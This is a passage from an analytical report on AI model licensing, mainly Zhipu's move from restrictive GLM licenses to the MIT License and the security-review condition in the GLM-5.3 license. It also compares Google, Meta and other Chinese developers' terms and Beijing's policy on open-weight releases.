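Developers who write such terms may know that they are hard to enforce. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, grants that "terms in a text file don't bring down bolts of lightning" and that a lawsuit may win only a promise to stop. But he argues that terms that sometimes fail can still be worth having.

The bans are most useful with firms that have lawyers. In its FAQ, Meta answers questions about the BSI Act, subsidiaries of EU companies and the definition of a monthly user, which are questions from people who have read the license and intend to follow it. Meta also invites government agencies and others with a prohibited use to write in, and promises to consider requests case by case. A ban can therefore make a cautious company stop and ask, even if the developer never sues anyone.

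Restrictions also give a developer grounds to end a license. BigScience says it included them so that the licensor could act against misuse. These grounds matter most where the license is otherwise irrevocable or, like Meta's, ends only on breach. Zhipu gains less from them because it can revoke GLM-4-9B's license without a reason, although a breach would make revocation easier to defend in court and in public. Ending the license of a cloud company that hosts the model could be effective, since the company is easy to identify and has a business to lose.

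### Google and Meta by 2026

Google and Meta have since moved some of their models to Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) warned that a lack of restrictions could increase the risk from malicious actors, but its *Gemma 4* (2026), published in April, promised developers that they could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The announcement doesn't explain how this fits with the earlier warning. Older Gemma models remain under the old terms, according to Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), so a firm that uses both generations has to follow two sets of rules.

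Meta's change was only partial. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists Apache 2.0 as the license for a 30-billion-parameter model released in August. In September, Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) described Western developers as adopting open licenses while leading Chinese developers were becoming more restrictive. In October, Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model under a custom license. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it for free.

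## The move to the MIT License and the GLM-5.3 security review

On April 14, 2025, Zhipu released six models under the MIT License, without any of the special terms it had been rewriting since 2022. The project's GitHub page, *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), lists two models with 9 billion parameters and four with 32 billion. Compared with the GLM-4-9B license, the following terms disappeared:

- commercial registration;
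- the "Built with glm-4" credit and the rule about naming derived models;
- the military ban;
- the national-security clause, and with it the duty to respect public order and local ethical standards;
- Zhipu's right to revoke the license without a reason;
- the choice of Chinese law and the Haidian court.

Under the MIT License, defense contractors and Chinese military institutes may build on these models without Zhipu's permission. Developers, including those in Taipei, no longer have to promise anything about national unity. Companies that run public chatbots in China must still follow the Interim Measures.

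Zhipu did not extend the new terms to its older models. A copy of the GLM-4-9B license file from July 2026 still has the 2024 text. GLM-4-9B is easy to confuse with GLM-4-9B-0414, which has a similar name, is the same size and appears on the same GitHub page. A business has to register before using GLM-4-9B but can use GLM-4-9B-0414 without registering.

### The US listing

In January 2025, three months before the MIT release, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on its Entity List. Companies need a government license to export American goods, software or technology to a listed organization. The department alleged that Zhipu had helped modernize China's military through its AI research. Zhipu denied this and said the decision had no factual basis.

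At the time, Zhipu's licenses for ChatGLM-6B and GLM-4-9B both banned military use. This does little to support Zhipu's denial, because the ban applied to people who received the weights. Zhipu could still work for the military or give a military customer separate permission. The ban's removal in April doesn't support the allegation either, since Zhipu dropped it along with registration, the naming rule and all the other terms. Zhipu has not publicly linked the listing to the license change.

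The listing restricts exports to Zhipu. It does not stop Americans from downloading the company's models or paying for them.

### The MIT period

DeepSeek had made the same move shortly before, releasing V3 under a custom license in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 under the MIT License in January 2025. Brand and Lambert credit R1 with leading many model developers, most of them Chinese, to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year. A registration form would have been a handicap for Zhipu once users could get a stronger model from DeepSeek without registering.

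Zhipu continued to use the MIT License from GLM-4.5 in July 2025 through GLM-5.2 in June 2026. By then, it was releasing its flagship model under that license. Invezz (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the largest GLM-4-0414 model.

Zhipu gave access as its reason. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes launch material that advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open" and free of regional restrictions. Jie Tang, the founder, said that the path to artificial general intelligence "must never be enclosed by high walls". Invezz notes that he said this the week Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, so the statement was also good marketing. His statement better explains why Zhipu kept the MIT License in 2026 than why the company adopted it in 2025.

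The license also let large cloud companies sell access to the model without paying Zhipu. In March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added GLM-5 to Bedrock, its Model as a Service platform, according to its announcement *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS could keep everything it charged customers for each request. It may have had a private arrangement with Zhipu, but the MIT License did not require one.

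### The GLM-5.3 license

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, without releasing the weights or announcing a license. It released the weights on August 25 under a custom license in Chinese and English. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, describes the license file as almost word for word the MIT text, with an explicit right to run, deploy and fine-tune the model. Unlike the GLM-130B license, the license covers both the weights and the code.

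Zhipu added one condition. A company must pass "Z.AI's security review" before it uses the model or anything derived from it for any commercial purpose, if two things are true:

- it or any of its affiliates operates a Model as a Service business;
- the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

The license defines Model as a Service as letting third parties run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. According to noze, the definition excludes end-user products that build the model into particular features and services that only relay requests to models hosted elsewhere.

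GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same month, has the plain MIT License. Some reports confuse it with GLM-5.3, so a company should check which model it has downloaded. According to noze, Hugging Face had recorded 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3 by September 2. Most early users were therefore probably not subject to the new condition.

GLM-5.3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because the condition requires one group of users to get the developer's approval. Under the G7's proposed labels it would be a "Weights Available" model. But the license has no military ban or national-security clause, and in practice nearly every company gets the same terms as under the MIT License. noze suggests that an Italian company simply note the condition in its compliance register.

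### Who needs a review

| Company | Sells access to models? | Group revenue above $10 billion? | Needs a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that hosts GLM-5.3 for paying developers | Yes | No | No |
| A cloud giant that hosts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large bank that uses it to summarize internal documents | No | Yes | No |
| A carmaker that builds it into a voice assistant | No | Yes | No |

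Both tests apply to the company as a whole, regardless of how it uses GLM-5.3. Amazon sells model access through Bedrock, so under this wording it would need a review even to use GLM-5.3 to plan its own warehouses. The exclusion for end-user products would not exempt it, because the exclusion only narrows the definition of a Model as a Service business, and Amazon still has such a business.

The bank and the carmaker avoid the review only while no company in their group sells model access. If the bank owns a software company that hosts models for other firms, the whole group may need a review, even if that subsidiary has never used GLM-5.3. The carmaker could also trigger a review itself by giving outside developers access to the model. A driver who asks the assistant for directions is using a feature of the car, but a developer who can send the model any prompt and build an app on the answers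 looks more like a customer of Model as a Service.

The start-up's difficulty is the word "affiliates". Brand and Lambert criticize the license for leaving it undefined, which they say adds uncertainty and discourages adoption. They also point out that the Chinese text uses 关联方, "related parties", which Chinese law defines. In an American contract, an affiliate is usually a company that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it. China's accounting standards also include an investor with significant influence, which may fall well short of control. The difference could matter a great deal to a host with a rich investor.

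Mistral, the French AI company, hosts GLM-5.3 and has revenue far below the threshold. In 2025, about 11% of Mistral was bought by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, whose revenue is far above the threshold. ASML would not normally count as Mistral's affiliate under a control test, but under the Chinese standard that would depend on how much influence it has over Mistral's decisions. A careful lawyer would probably ask Zhipu to confirm its interpretation in writing.

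### A safety check or a commercial gate

Zhipu was concerned about the safety of GLM-5.3, writing on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu planned to hold the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Zhipu released the weights three days early. OpenAI and Anthropic keep lasting controls on their most capable cyber models by requiring organizations to register. Zhipu could not do that with weights that anyone can download, but it could still ask the biggest hosts how they detect and block attackers.

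A sensible argument for starting with the biggest hosts is that a few cloud companies serve a very large number of customers and can see what those customers send to the model, which Zhipu cannot. Reviewing five or six of them would also take less work than reviewing thousands of small firms.

As a safety measure, though, the condition has large gaps. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 and run it privately, or rent it from a small host that has never had a review. Revenue is also a poor measure of risk. A retailer with a small model-hosting subsidiary needs approval, while a specialist host with more GLM-5.3 traffic and weaker monitoring does not. If Zhipu mainly wanted to prevent misuse, it would make more sense to base the threshold on traffic or require all hosts to monitor for attacks.

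The commercial reading fits the threshold better. The threshold catches the companies that can take the most business from Zhipu's own hosting platform and are best able to pay. On October 6, AWS added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock and agreed to share revenue with Zhipu based on usage, according to 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Chinese business news report. 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道* adds that Zhipu had recently made similar deals with several other overseas cloud companies and with Alibaba Cloud. Huawei Cloud already offered GLM-5.3 and had agreed in principle to a similar deal. Zhipu had earlier said it wanted overseas revenue sharing to become a substantial line of business.

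None of these reports mentions the security review, and the license does not require payment. AWS might have passed a review and negotiated payment separately, or the contract might have replaced the public license. AWS may also have agreed to pay for technical support or early access to later models. Still, a company that needs Zhipu's approval is less able to refuse a revenue share than AWS was in March, when it could use GLM-5 under the MIT License.

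Zhipu probably had both security and commercial aims. The delay is good evidence that it took the cyber risk seriously, but the delay was already over when the license took effect. The $10 billion threshold and the deals that followed make more sense as business decisions.

The wording gives Zhipu wide discretion under either reading. Brand and Lambert quote the clause as leaving the scope and method of the review to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI". A rejected company could argue in court that Zhipu had acted unreasonably, but the clause sets no criteria or deadline. It is also unclear what the review would cover. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, so Zhipu could presumably examine a host's defenses against hackers, its screening of customers or the model's behavior.

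While Zhipu is on the Entity List, an American cloud company could also need an export license from the Commerce Department to give Zhipu non-public technical information for a review. A review based on published documents would be easier, but Zhipu would learn less from it.

### Compared with the 2023 form and other Chinese licenses

Unlike the 2023 questionnaire, which Zhipu asked every business to fill in, the GLM-5.3 review is part of the license, applies to very few companies and clearly allows Zhipu to refuse. The 2026 terms are better for small firms but worse for large cloud companies.

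The review should also be easier to enforce than the questionnaire. Zhipu can check a large cloud provider's website to see whether it offers GLM-5.3. The provider also has a reputation and other business with AI developers to protect, so a public complaint from Zhipu might be enough to make it comply. Internal use by the same company would be no easier to detect than before.

Other Chinese developers have tightened their terms further. Brand and Lambert report that the license for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs an inference or fine-tuning service. The license for MiniMax M3, from a Shanghai company, requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and lists prohibited uses. Brand and Lambert describe Zhipu's $10 billion threshold as very high for a license of this kind. According to Webster, Alibaba has also begun seeking a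 share of outside hosts' revenue.

Training a flagship model is expensive for all these companies, and a cloud company with more computing power can sell access to the model without having paid for any of the training. Kimi K3's license addresses this openly by calling for a commercial agreement. Zhipu's license calls for a security review, which sounds less like a demand for payment but leaves the host less sure what it has to do.

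### Why Beijing has not barred open releases

The removal of the national-security clause raises the question of whether the Chinese government minded. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights but has evidently not yet found the risk unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness but also for security and controllability, and Webster thinks officials have yet to decide how to balance these goals.

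In his account, open releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting expensive American models. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban. People in China have to identify themselves to get online and use the main platforms, developers build some political discipline into the weights, and running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. If he is right, a national-unity clause in a model license added little to the government's existing control.

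Cyberattacks seem to him a more plausible reason for a policy change. But an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model, and China was already vulnerable to well-equipped adversaries. A biological or chemical incident could also alarm officials, though they might respond by requiring safer training rather than banning open weights. Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones by the common Silicon Valley estimate, so officials may expect new dangers to appear in the United States first, giving them time to react.

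Webster published this on August 17, between the launch of GLM-5.3 and the release of its weights. Zhipu's release of the weights eight days later supports his view that greater cyber capability would not automatically bring a ban. The support is modest because nobody outside the company and the government knows whether officials had any part in the delay or even looked at the model.

### GLM-5.4 and the position in December 2026

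Zhipu was even slower to open its next flagship, GLM-5.4. It released the model to subscribers of its coding service on November 23 and said other developers would get access after a safety assessment, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Those developers got access on December 2 at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Zhipu also planned to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but gave no date, as quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026).

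Mistral began offering GLM-5.4 from its own European infrastructure on December 2. If Zhipu had not published the weights by then, Mistral must have received them under a private agreement. For a large host, such an agreement may matter more than whatever license Zhipu eventually releases the weights under.

As of early December there was no public license for GLM-5.4, and no public record of any company passing or failing the GLM-5.3 review.
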